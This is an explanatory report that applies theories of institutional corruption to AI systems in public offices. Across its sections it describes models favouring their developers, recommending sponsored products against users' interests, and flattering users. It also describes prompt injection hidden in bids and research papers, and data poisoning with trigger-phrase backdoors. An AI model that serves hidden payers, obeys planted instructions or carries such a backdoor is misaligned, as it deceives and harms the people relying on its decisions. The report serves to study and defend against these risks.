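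The Federalist Papers, essays written to defend the proposed US Constitution, describe a branch of Congress "dependent upon the People alone". Lessig took independence to mean depending on the right thing. An independent judge, for example, depends on the law, so she is not free to do as she likes. Congress has also come to depend on its funders, which conflicts with its dependence on the people. Lessig's term for this is "dependence corruption".

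Dependence corruption is a property of the institution as a whole, so nobody can find it by examining one politician. Lessig did not blame a representative for raising campaign money within such a system, but he did blame her for making no effort to change it. *Institutional Corruption and the Rule of Law* (Gowder, 2014) similarly treats dependence corruption as a reason for reform rather than blame.

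### Thompson's two kinds of corruption

The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed the idea of institutional corruption in the 1990s. His main case was the Keating Five, US senators who improperly intervened with regulators to help Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan businessman who had donated to their campaigns. At least some of the senators did not seem to have corrupt motives, since American legislators are supposed to raise campaign money and help constituents. Thompson thought their conduct could still damage democracy as much as bribery does.

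*Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson, 2018) distinguishes individual from institutional corruption by what the official gains, what the outsider gets, and what connects the two. A permit officer who takes 10,000 to approve a builder's plans commits individual corruption, because he gains personally, the builder gets a specific decision, and both intend the exchange.

Suppose instead that donations from a builders' association pay for part of the permit department's budget, and that large donors can easily get a meeting with the department's head. The department gets money it needs for its work, and the donors get access rather than a promised approval. Nobody has to intend an exchange. The corruption is institutional if arrangements like this tend to subvert the department's procedures. Many real cases fall between the two kinds.

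The remedies differ too. A city can end bribery without replacing the bribes, but a department that refuses donations still has to pay its staff. Thompson therefore holds that reformers must find a better source for whatever the institution legitimately needs. For example, drug research needs funding, but it doesn't have to come directly from drug companies.

Thompson doubted that dependence was the best test of institutional corruption. A lobbyist may gain access by socialising with a politician who doesn't depend on him, and a politician's dependence on a special mortgage deal looks like ordinary individual corruption. Lessig accepted both points and claimed only that conflicting dependence is one form of institutional corruption, often easier to recognise than damage to the democratic process. Thompson agreed that this helps with campaign finance, where the pattern of donations is plain,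 but he found the test much less useful for deciding how to regulate lobbying or conflicts of interest.

### Objections to the theory

To call a dependence improper, we need to know what the proper one is. Critics ask who decides what is proper, and whether the standard comes from democracy in general or from one country's constitution. Lessig relied on the US Constitution. The election-law scholar Richard Hasen objected that Lessig had taken the phrase about depending on the people out of context, and that it had nothing to do with corruption. The Constitutional Accountability Center defended Lessig, arguing that the framers did understand corruption as improper dependence.

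Thompson's reply doesn't rely on American history. People who disagree about the best form of democracy still share some principles, such as a fair chance to take part in decisions and to hold representatives to account, and these are enough to identify many abuses. This seems right for public offices, since a law or council resolution usually states their task. It works less well for a private chatbot, because a company may legitimately design its product to make money.

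Lessig's earlier definition said that institutional corruption weakens an institution "especially by" weakening the public's trust in it. Lessig Wiki's *Institutional Corruption* raises another objection, that people may greatly trust a corrupt institution. It also includes a comment that if the definition includes outcomes, researchers can't call anything corrupt until they see how things end. The point about trust matters for machines that politicians advertise as incorruptible, because people might trust a rigged permit system more than the honest clerks it replaced.

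Lessig partly met this objection in his later definition, where he called the clause about trust "technically redundant" and said he included it to direct research. A loss of trust counts only if the institution needs trust to do its work, as public health authorities do when they give advice. Thompson goes further and treats lost trust and lost effectiveness as consequences of institutional corruption rather than conditions of it. His version suits AI better because it would let investigators object to a harmful arrangement before the public heard of it.

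Critics also worry that the theory condemns ordinary politics. If a union helps a party win and the party then passes laws that help unions recruit, that may just be political mobilisation. Lessig compared a union that turns out its members for friendly candidates with a business association that funds friendly candidates. His test was whether any citizen could choose to join the group on which politicians depend. Every adult citizen can offer a vote, but most can't afford to become an important donor, so only the association creates a conflicting dependence. Thompson thinks that citizens and their representatives have to draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence, and that they might reasonably forbid some union donations too, such as those from a secret fund that members never approved.

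Hasen argued that the real complaint about donors is inequality, and that calling it corruption obscures this. In *Corrupt and Unequal, Both* (2015), Lessig replied that campaign funding is both corrupt and unequal. Funding can be corrupt without being unequal. If a foreign government paid for every campaign, citizens would have equally little influence over the money, but Congress would still depend on the wrong party.

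A broader worry is that the term "institutional corruption" could come to cover every kind of institutional failure. One critic's example is a company whose pollution lowers its prices, which is better described as a market failure. Thompson replies that institutional corruption requires an outside influence to distort the institution's own procedures, through officials or agents who are responsible to its members or to citizens. The same limit is useful for AI, since a model that misreads a form isn't corrupt merely because a company made it.

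### A map of dependencies

A council's permit decisions should depend only on its building standard and the builder's plans. If the council uses an AI system, it also depends on several parties to keep the system running. Relying on them is no more improper than relying on an electricity company, unless a party's own interests can alter the decisions.

| Party | Proper dependence | Competing dependence | Path to the outputs |
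|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A model that works as described and follows the council's rules | The developer's revenue and reputation, or its owner's opinions | Training, built-in instructions and updates |
| Computing supplier | Reliable capacity at the agreed price | The supplier's other products and investments | Cutting off a model, or making rival models cheaper |
| Advertisers and other payers | Money without conditions attached | The payer's sales or political aims | Instructions to favour the payer, or changes to the model itself |
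| Users who rate answers | Evidence about mistakes and unmet needs | Users' liking for agreeable answers | Ratings that the developer uses in training |
| Agency that controls the data | Accurate records, read as the law requires | Savings targets or a wish to look successful | Choice of records, categories and cut-off scores |

The evidence is much better for some of these dependencies than for others. Researchers and companies have documented that developers, sponsors and user ratings influence what models write, but mostly in chatbots rather than in systems used in public offices.

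### Developers and their owners

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was searching Musk's posts on the social network X before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. A model that looks up its owner's opinion can follow it without being told to, just as a candidate in Lesterland can cater to the Lesters without hearing from each of them. But the searches alone don't show how much Musk's views changed the answers.

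Developers can also shape answers through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. According to xAI's head of engineering, someone had changed Grok's system prompt to make the model reject sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Political interests can directly shape answers this way, and users normally can't see the instructions.

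Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether the story was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other AI models scored the answers for favourable language, content and completeness, without being told which model had written them. Finke and Casper had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

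A company's models might seem lenient towards it only because its scandals are minor, or because the models are lenient about everything. The analysis adjusted for both. In an invented example, answers are scored from 0 (wholly unfavourable) to 1 (wholly favourable), and other companies' models average 0.40 both on stories about xAI and on all other stories. If xAI's models average 0.40 on stories about other companies but 0.55 on stories about xAI, their partiality is 0.15.

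Finke and Casper found about the same figure for xAI. Partiality was 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI, and each of the four results is very unlikely to be due to chance. They found no evidence of partiality for Alibaba, Meta or Google. One of the test stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts. When asked what the user should do about it, Grok 4.3 recommended no change and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed, though the model's answer isn't evidence that xAI fixed anything.

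The effects were small enough that no one would notice them in a single conversation. At all four companies, the newest model was the least partial. The problem may be shrinking, newer models may be better at recognising a test, or the pattern may be a coincidence. The sample contained few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the results for them may not apply to other stories.

Finke and Casper could not tell why the partiality arose. A company may have intended it, it may have come from training data that included employees' favourable remarks, or the model may have developed it by itself because protecting its maker served some other goal it had learned. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks its model Claude to be even-handed on political topics, but also to be quite cautious about harming the company's reputation or finances through its own actions.

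Another experiment suggests that a name may be enough to produce some of this favouritism. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models more strongly associated "good" with whichever company matched the identity researchers had given them. Models told they were Kingo, a fictional system, favoured Ramp AI, its fictional developer. Because Ramp AI does not exist, no real company could have trained the models to favour it. These were tests of association, though, and a model might associate a company with good things without awarding it a contract.

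The bias does not always favour the maker. In one test, *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how tagging different companies in a social media post changed models' forecasts of whether language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 per cent higher when the post tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 per cent lower when the post tagged Google.

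None of these experiments involved a public decision. Suppose a council asks its permit system to summarise complaints about the suppliers bidding to replace it, one of which developed the current system. If two bids are nearly equal, a slightly gentler summary of one supplier's failures could decide the contract. A developer that wanted a stronger effect could try to train a hidden loyalty into the model, and ordinary testing might miss it.

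### Advertisers and other payers

AI services have recently begun to earn money from advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google put advertisements in its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026. The pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

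Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what models do when a sponsor's interests conflict with a user's. The models acted as assistants on a travel site, and the system prompt mildly encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines. The traveller could choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost about half as much. The marketing site Goodie reports that 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent, so favouring the sponsor is not inevitable.

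Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. When a traveller had already asked to book the cheaper airline, these models still brought up the sponsored one in 42 per cent of cases. In about 72 per cent of those cases, they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

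The results were worse when the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described money troubles. The system prompt told the models to promote the lenders. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any mention of the lenders or of payday loans as promotion, but a check of 30 answers suggested that this method inflated the count by less than 2 per cent.

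The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored-flight rate of only 4.7 per cent because they had given the model that scored the answers too little room to finish scoring. The main finding is more reliable because two teams using mostly different models both found that a mild instruction often outweighed the traveller's interest.

A traveller can easily resist the effect. When users asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the ten open models and from 53 per cent to zero for OpenAI's two. But a builder applying for a permit usually can't instruct the council's software in this way, and he may never learn that it has a sponsor.

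These experiments show that the path works, but not how many companies use it. *TourMart* (2026) notes that there is no public measure of how much a deployed travel assistant's wording steers customers against their interests. Companies do test whether a change in wording increases bookings, but a more manipulative recommendation can increase bookings as much as a better one.

In the future, advertisers might influence a model's answers without leaving an instruction to find. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes identifying the parts of a model that make it more likely to recommend a brand, then letting advertisers bid to strengthen them. The auction would charge more for, or discourage, changes that made answers worse for users. The paper describes a design rather than a product. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the possibility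 that a model's political answers might also depend on which party has paid the company.

Thompson's point about replacing institutional gain also applies to AI developers. A developer needs money for computing and staff, so a government that objects to advertising in the systems it uses has to accept another source of funds, most obviously its own payments. A developer that gives up advertising while its rivals keep it may also lose ground to them, like a politician who stops raising money while opponents continue.

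### Users who reward flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

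Training can favour flattery without any engineer asking for it. Suppose training scores answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for user approval. An honest answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.58. If the two measures count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. In this example, training favours flattery once approval counts for more than 40 per cent of the total.

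Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The formal tests looked good, however, and OpenAI released the new version because users in a small trial liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. User approval had therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to launch it. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the old version the next day. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

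This is the clearest documented case of a dependence changing a widely used model, although OpenAI's account of the causes was an early assessment of its own product. It fits Lessig's definition of corruption poorly, because no group seems to have used the ratings strategically to distort the model, and the company reversed the change within days. It also complicates Lessig's test of whether anyone can join the group with influence. All of ChatGPT's users could rate its answers, much as all citizens can vote, but their combined approval still made the answers worse.

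Another problem in a permit office is that builders would rate the system. Builders like approvals, so a system trained on their ratings would tend to approve more plans. The building standard protects the families who will live in the buildings, but they don't rate the system.

### Computing suppliers and data controllers

A company that rents out computing power has little reason to care whether a permit office approves one builder's extension, but it can still influence the office by deciding which models remain available and on what terms. If the company owns part of one developer, it could charge more to run rival developers' models, and the council might switch models to save money. This effect is possible but not documented.

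Customers may have little control over the models they use. Maier and colleagues could still access only two of the four OpenAI models from Wu and colleagues' advertising study. One of those, GPT-4o, recommended the sponsored flight 45 per cent of the time in their test, compared with about 71 per cent implied by the original results. They thought OpenAI had most likely changed the model while keeping its name. The change probably helped users, but if a similar change moved a council's refusal rate that much overnight, the council's policy would have changed without a vote.

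The agency that controls the data influences the decision more directly, because it chooses which records the system sees, how past cases are labeled and what score triggers action. A permit office that labels every past refusal as correct will train its old mistakes into the new system. If its managers also need to show savings, they have little reason to look for those mistakes. Robodebt, which used unlawful income averaging and was supposed to save money, is a documented example from ordinary automation. Albania's AI minister, Diella, similarly depends on the state agency that runs it.

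### Whose dependence is it?

A politician depends on donors because she wants to stay in office, and she can work out what they would like without being told. Permit software depends on its developer in a different sense, because its outputs result from the developer's choices but, as far as anyone knows, it has no stake in pleasing the developer. In most of these cases, then, an institution rather than the software is dependent in Lessig's sense, and the software passes the effects of that dependence on to the people it serves.

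In the travel experiments, the site's owner wanted money from airlines and told the model to favour them, so a model that recommended an expensive flight was obeying its principal at its client's expense. Judged only by its loyalty to the owner, the model did nothing wrong. But the site's dependence on airlines conflicted with the traveller's reliance on its advice.

A possible exception is a model that learned by itself that protecting its maker served its goals. The dependence would then be partly the model's own, and replacing the site's or council's funding would not remove it. Finke and Casper treat this as one of three hypotheses, and their experiment can't distinguish it from the other two.

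A council that wants to know whether its permit system has a conflicting dependence should therefore begin with its own position. Suppose its supplier demands a change that would cost the council or its residents 200,000. If the council could move to another supplier for 50,000, it can refuse and leave. But if it has dismissed its permit officers and leaving would cost 2 million, it has reason to give in. The model could be identical in both cases, but only in the second does the council's dependence change its decisions.

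Individual officials may be blameless here, as Lessig thought most members of Congress were. The employee who renews the contract each year does so to keep the office open. Lessig blames people who could reduce the dependence but don't try.

### Does a state run by AI need its citizens?

The same reasoning can apply to a whole government. Elections make a state depend on its citizens, and so does its need for taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. An unpopular ruler has to worry that people will strike, resign or refuse orders. If AI systems do more of the state's work, and the companies that own them pay more of its taxes, citizens lose some of this leverage and the companies gain some. Kulveit and colleagues call the broader loss of human influence as AI takes over such roles "gradual disempowerment". Finke and Casper suggest that AI systems which distort what people know could contribute to it.

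In Lessig's terms, this would be a second dependence that grew as the first weakened. Voters would keep the "ultimate influence" they have in Lesterland, but a government that relied on a few companies to pay benefits and issue permits would hesitate to regulate them.

The argument is speculative and may overstate how much protection human staff provide. Robodebt went ahead despite doubts from the government's own lawyers. Citizens who still have free elections and independent courts could also make a government change its suppliers. The danger is greater where elections and courts are already weak, because the state's need for willing workers may be one of the few restraints left.

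## How can interested parties sway an AI system through the material it reads?

The developers, sponsors and data controllers of an AI permit system can influence it before any application arrives. A builder can influence it through the application he writes. Builders have always worded their applications carefully, but a human officer could also visit the site, phone the neighbours or remember that the builder's last house leaked. Software that decides from documents is limited to the information in them, and most of them come from the applicant.

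### Why organised interests win over regulators

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued that government power can help an industry as easily as hurt it, so industries try to obtain regulation that suits them. He concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Mancur Olson the idea that a small group of producers can organise more successfully than a large group of consumers.

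Suppose a new fire door rule adds 100 to the cost of each of 10,000 building projects, and one manufacturer receives all the money. The manufacturer would gain 1 million, so it will spend a good deal to get the rule. No builder would spend more than 100 to stop it, and most will never hear of it.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with him. An essay in ProMarket faults him for overclaiming, and governments have certainly imposed rules that industries fought. But his reasoning about who bothers to seek influence doesn't depend on industries always winning.

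Applicants who file many applications have more reason to pay for wording that an AI system favors. Suppose a consultant charges 20,000 to find phrasing that raises the chance of approval from a permit system by two percentage points. The phrasing is worth 200 to a family with one application worth 10,000 if approved. It is worth 0.02 × 400 × 10,000 = 80,000 to a developer with 400 such applications, so only the developer pays for it. The developer's share of approvals can then grow without any official receiving a donation or the promise of a job.

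### Controlling what the regulator reads

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how participants can win over an agency by controlling what it reads. American administrative law doesn't limit the information they send to an agency, and it gives them incentives to send too much. Staff can't keep up with the technical detail. In a later version of the article, Wagner added that the decisions become hard for anyone but the best-informed insiders to follow, even though the rules responsible were meant to make decisions more open.

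One experiment suggests that an AI system would be only a partial remedy for information overload, even though it can read 10,000 pages without getting tired. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other AI agents represented restaurants and building contractors. The researchers measured customers' total benefit, the value of the orders that met their needs minus the prices they paid. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, this benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

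Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. The researchers suspected that their own design choices contributed to this, and no one in this market was trying to overload the buyers. Still, a bidder may be able to hide an awkward fact from an AI system by burying it in a long file.

### Tailoring, gaming and hidden instructions

A builder tailors his application honestly when he reads the council's standard and adds a second fire exit, which makes the building safer, or when he moves his drainage figures to the page where the form asks for them, which makes the file clearer.

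Gaming a measure means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. In the basic model, an office announces a rule, and applicants who know the rule change what the office sees whenever the benefit outweighs the effort and expense.

Suppose a council scores the safety plans in its tenders from 0 to 100 and shortlists every firm that gets at least 60, because firms that work safely tend to write plans of that standard. Call the pass mark t and the score of a firm's unpolished plan s. If consultants charge k for each extra point and a place on the shortlist is worth b, a firm below the pass mark will pay them when k(t − s) ≤ b, that is, when s ≥ t − b/k.

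If a place is worth 10,000 and each point costs 500, a firm can afford up to 20 points. Every firm with an unpolished score of 40 or more will therefore reach the shortlist, including many that don't work safely. The council could anticipate this and raise the pass mark to 80. Only firms with an unpolished score of at least 60 could then afford to pass, so the shortlist would be right again. But a safe firm with an unpolished score of 65 would have to spend 7,500 on better prose to get a place it already deserved.

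The higher pass mark also fails if polish costs some firms less than others. A large, careless firm that scores 45 and has its own writers might pay only 250 per point, so it could reach 80 for 8,750. A small, safe firm that scores 60 and pays 600 per point would need 12,000, which is more than the place is worth. The council would then get a worse shortlist, with the careless firm on it and the safe one left out.

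Firms can gain points through polished writing, which language models make very cheap. If a point costs 10 rather than 500, any firm can afford a perfect score, and the council learns nothing from the scores. The same incentive would do some good if firms could gain points only by working more safely.

The most direct method is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reviews together as text. If a council uses a model to assess a builder's application, the model may follow a command in the builder's letter as though the council had written it. The builder could then win approval without meeting the criteria or even appearing to meet them.

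### Where persuasion ends

One way to distinguish persuasion from improper influence is to ask whether the office could give the influence as a reason for its decision, which is roughly what Ceva and Ferretti expect officials to be able to do for one another. An office can justify approving a builder's plans because they include a second fire exit, but not because a sentence in the file told it to. The builder would not want that second explanation written down, and an applicant whose method works only while the office is unaware of it is not persuading the office.

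Some cases fall in between. If the words "modest family extension" tip a decision, the office couldn't defend the decision, but the builder has done nothing wrong by describing his house favorably. The fault is in a system that gives weight to the phrase. A false statement about the drainage, however, is a lie whether a person or a machine reads it.

A hidden instruction in a single bidder's file is, like a forged certificate, closer to fraud than to corruption, but one that works in many tenders amounts to capture. If an employee sold the bidder details of how the system reads files, that sale is corruption in the ordinary sense.

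### Hidden instructions in research papers

The best-documented cases come from peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers for journals and conferences. A reviewer is much like a permit officer, because the journal delegates a decision to the reviewer, and that decision depends on a document written by someone who badly wants a favourable answer. Some reviewers now give the paper to a language model.

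In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post work before publication. The instructions were invisible to human readers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the known phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the review in detail, including which strengths to praise and how to make any weakness sound minor.

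Lin found no cases on four other sites for unpublished papers. But he regarded 18 cases as a minimum, because his search could find only instructions that authors had forgotten to remove before posting their papers publicly. An author can hide an instruction in the confidential copy sent to a conference and delete it from the public version.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI, but Lin rejected this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A real trap would make the AI system produce something odd that didn't benefit the author, such as a review of a different paper. He also noticed that many of the instructions used almost identical wording, which suggests that researchers copied the idea from one another, perhaps without much thought. He therefore classed the practice as a "questionable research practice", which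 is less serious than fabricating data.

Lin cites research in which hidden text raised the average score in AI-written reviews from 5.34 to 7.99, and the reviews agreed with the planted content up to 90 per cent of the time. In other tests he cites, models followed hidden instructions 98.6 per cent of the time. In Lin's own tests, however, the hidden text made no difference when the person using the model explicitly asked for criticism. An author's hidden instruction is therefore more likely to influence the output when a reviewer asks only for "a review" than when the reviewer asks for the paper's three worst flaws.

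These figures come from research published by 2025. They measure what an AI system writes, not the decision of an editor, who may also have two human reviews. The number of exposed reviews is also uncertain. Lin cites an estimate that AI may have substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after the release of ChatGPT.

Publishers and conferences have responded with different rules on AI in peer review. In July 2025 Elsevier prohibited reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Of 100 leading medical journals, 46 banned it and 22 gave no guidance. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs a large AI conference, added an AI-written review to the human reviews of every paper, starting with its 2026 conference. The AI review carries no score, and people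 make the final decision.

The conference's policy of giving every paper an AI review is sensible in one respect, since organisers who choose the model and its instructions can also test them. When reviewers use AI secretly, nobody knows which system to protect. But the policy also gives every author a reason to tailor their paper to the AI reviewer.

### What sways a shopping agent

Researchers have tested AI shopping agents more thoroughly than AI reviewers. These agents choose products for a customer, much as a purchasing system chooses suppliers. The experiments measure honest tailoring, mild gaming, and outright manipulation.

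In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, then recorded what three AI models bought. Because the changes were random, differences in purchases had to come from them and not from product quality.

All three models tended to choose cheaper products with better ratings, but a product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product about five times as often when it appeared in the middle of the top row instead of the bottom right corner. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first had about the same effect as halving its price. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce its influence.

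Badges also affected the models' choices. If a model would normally choose a product 10 per cent of the time, marking it as sponsored lowered that rate to between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent. Marking it as the shop's "overall pick" raised the rate to 20 per cent with GPT-4.1, 24 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models apparently penalised advertising but relied on the shop's own endorsement, so a seller could gain by influencing whoever awards that badge. A poster by the same team, which includes newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, reports effects in the same directions.

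Sellers can also change their own product descriptions. The researchers asked a second AI system to rewrite one product's description to attract the AI buyer, without inventing any features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but a few had very large effects, including a gain of 23.6 points for a phone cover. A supplier could make a hundred such attempts at little expense and benefit even if only a few worked.

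A percentage of choices can hide how strong an influence is, because models can't choose a product more than 100 per cent of the time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore measured influence in money. They showed models two matched products, added one sentence to the description of the first, such as a claim that it was a best-seller, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. They used the price increase as the measure of the sentence's influence.

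In 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines, six of the sentences or phrasings won at least 95 per cent of the time when prices were equal. Although their win rates were similar, one was worth only 1.6 per cent of the price and another 21.4 per cent. The strongest would let a seller of $100 headphones charge about $121 and still win half the sales. GPT-4o, the model studied most closely, is now old, and a claim about sales can be useful information if it is true. But the models could not check it, and a bidder who could gain that much from one unchecked sentence would have little need to bribe anyone.

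An interested party can sway an AI system without writing anything about the product. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) studied AI systems that set prices in simulated markets with two or three firms. They left the market figures unchanged and altered only the formatting, the order of the competitors or the commentary around the figures. These changes shifted the prices, and the tone of the commentary had the largest effect. The effects also spread to rival firms and their customers. Larger models were not consistently harder to sway.

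### Tricks that newer models resist

Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation in their simulated market. Some businesses described themselves honestly, while others claimed fake awards, invented happy customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or included text disguised as instructions to the buyer's software. The researchers compared how many of three possible payments the manipulative businesses received.

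The results varied greatly between models. When given false instructions, GPT-4o and two small openly available models often sent every payment to the manipulative business. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the manipulative businesses fewer than one payment on average in most cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the tactics, but the most aggressive false instructions raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are better evidence that resistance varies than of what an attacker could achieve today.

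Even a very low success rate may not protect an office that handles many files. Suppose a hidden instruction works 1 per cent of the time and a developer includes one in each of 100 applications. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the developer offered bribes to 100 officers, at least one would almost certainly report him, but software that ignores an instruction without reporting it lets him keep trying.

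Every model, including those that resisted these tricks, strongly favoured the first offer to arrive when several businesses made offers. The first offer won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, while the third almost never won in many tests. The least biased result was 60 per cent for the first offer and 13 per cent for the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by responding faster than by improving its food. Public tenders partly avoid this problem because a common deadline removes the advantage of speed, but someone still has to decide the order in which the system reads the bids.

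### When every seller exaggerates

Newer models that ignore hidden commands can still accept plausible claims. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up two markets of real software tools that retrieve data about Amazon products or Instagram accounts. Each market had ten tools and 360 questions. They first ran every tool on every question to find out which questions each tool could answer.

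AI sellers then rewrote the tools' descriptions over many rounds. They were told only to get their tool chosen more often, with no instruction to exaggerate or to be honest. The buyers, two commercial AI agents, one running Claude Opus 5 and the other GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

With all five models, the sellers claimed more and more. With four of them the exaggeration stayed mild, and the buyers answered about as many questions as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. The buyers then tended to choose by position in the list, and their success on the Amazon questions fell from 89 per cent to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from choosing at random.

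The strategic classification model predicts this result when polishing a description takes almost no effort. The bad tools' descriptions adopted the wording that had identified the good tools, so the wording no longer distinguished them. The experiment deliberately removed prices, sellers' names and records of past use, and a buyer with that information would probably have done better. A council that scores only the text of a bid also chooses to exclude such information.

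Honest sellers suffer too. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and market, the most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of its share. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier research with a similar result, in which planted text made AI search assistants promote one seller and disparage its rivals. Each seller gained by planting such text, but as more of them did so, the assistants recommended all the products less often. Klitgaard saw the same kind of dilemma in business bribery.

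None of these experiments or cases involved a public tender. Outsiders could find the 18 research papers because anyone can search arXiv, but bids are usually confidential, and a losing firm rarely sees the winner's file. A hidden instruction in a bid could therefore go unnoticed for years unless the buyer looked for it. According to Lin, job applicants have already hidden text in their CVs to get past automated screening. A firm bidding for a road contract has a much larger financial incentive to do the same.

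## How can interested parties sway an AI system through its training data?

Someone who changes a model can sway its decisions on files they have never touched, whereas a hidden instruction in a bid works only while the model is reading that bid. One way to change a model is data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to alter how the trained system behaves. Training can also be influenced openly. Governments publish newspapers that may end up in training data, users rate answers, and developers choose what their own models learn.

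### Who can reach the training data

Much of the text used in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, comes from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment can cheaply try to add to it, but they can't tell whether a developer will collect or discard their text until the next model comes out. Any effect the text has may last as long as that model stays in use.

Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Ordinary web users can't reach these later stages, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out, but the developer's staff and the contractors who write examples and rate answers can. An interested party would have to join them or pay one of them, which takes more effort or money than posting comments but gives him more control. In one experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM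 Post-Training* (2026), altering about 90 of 24,500 examples made a model obey harmful requests more than 90 per cent of the time when they contained a trigger phrase. Other attempts largely fail. An attack reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tried to make models insert chosen content into their answers and succeeded at most 7.4 per cent of the time, even with a tenth of the examples poisoned. An effect at this stage lasts until the developer notices it or further training removes it.

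The office that uses the model may later update it with its own cases. Its staff, contractors and applicants can then affect what goes into the training data. Suppose a council retrains its permit model each year on the previous year's 10,000 files, and one property developer submitted 400 of them. He has written 4 per cent of the examples just by applying for permits. If he always calls his extensions "modest" and most of them win approval, the model may learn to approve extensions described that way. If it then approves more of them, those approvals become examples for the following year, so the effect could last through several updates.

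### How 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. This made larger models seem safer, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

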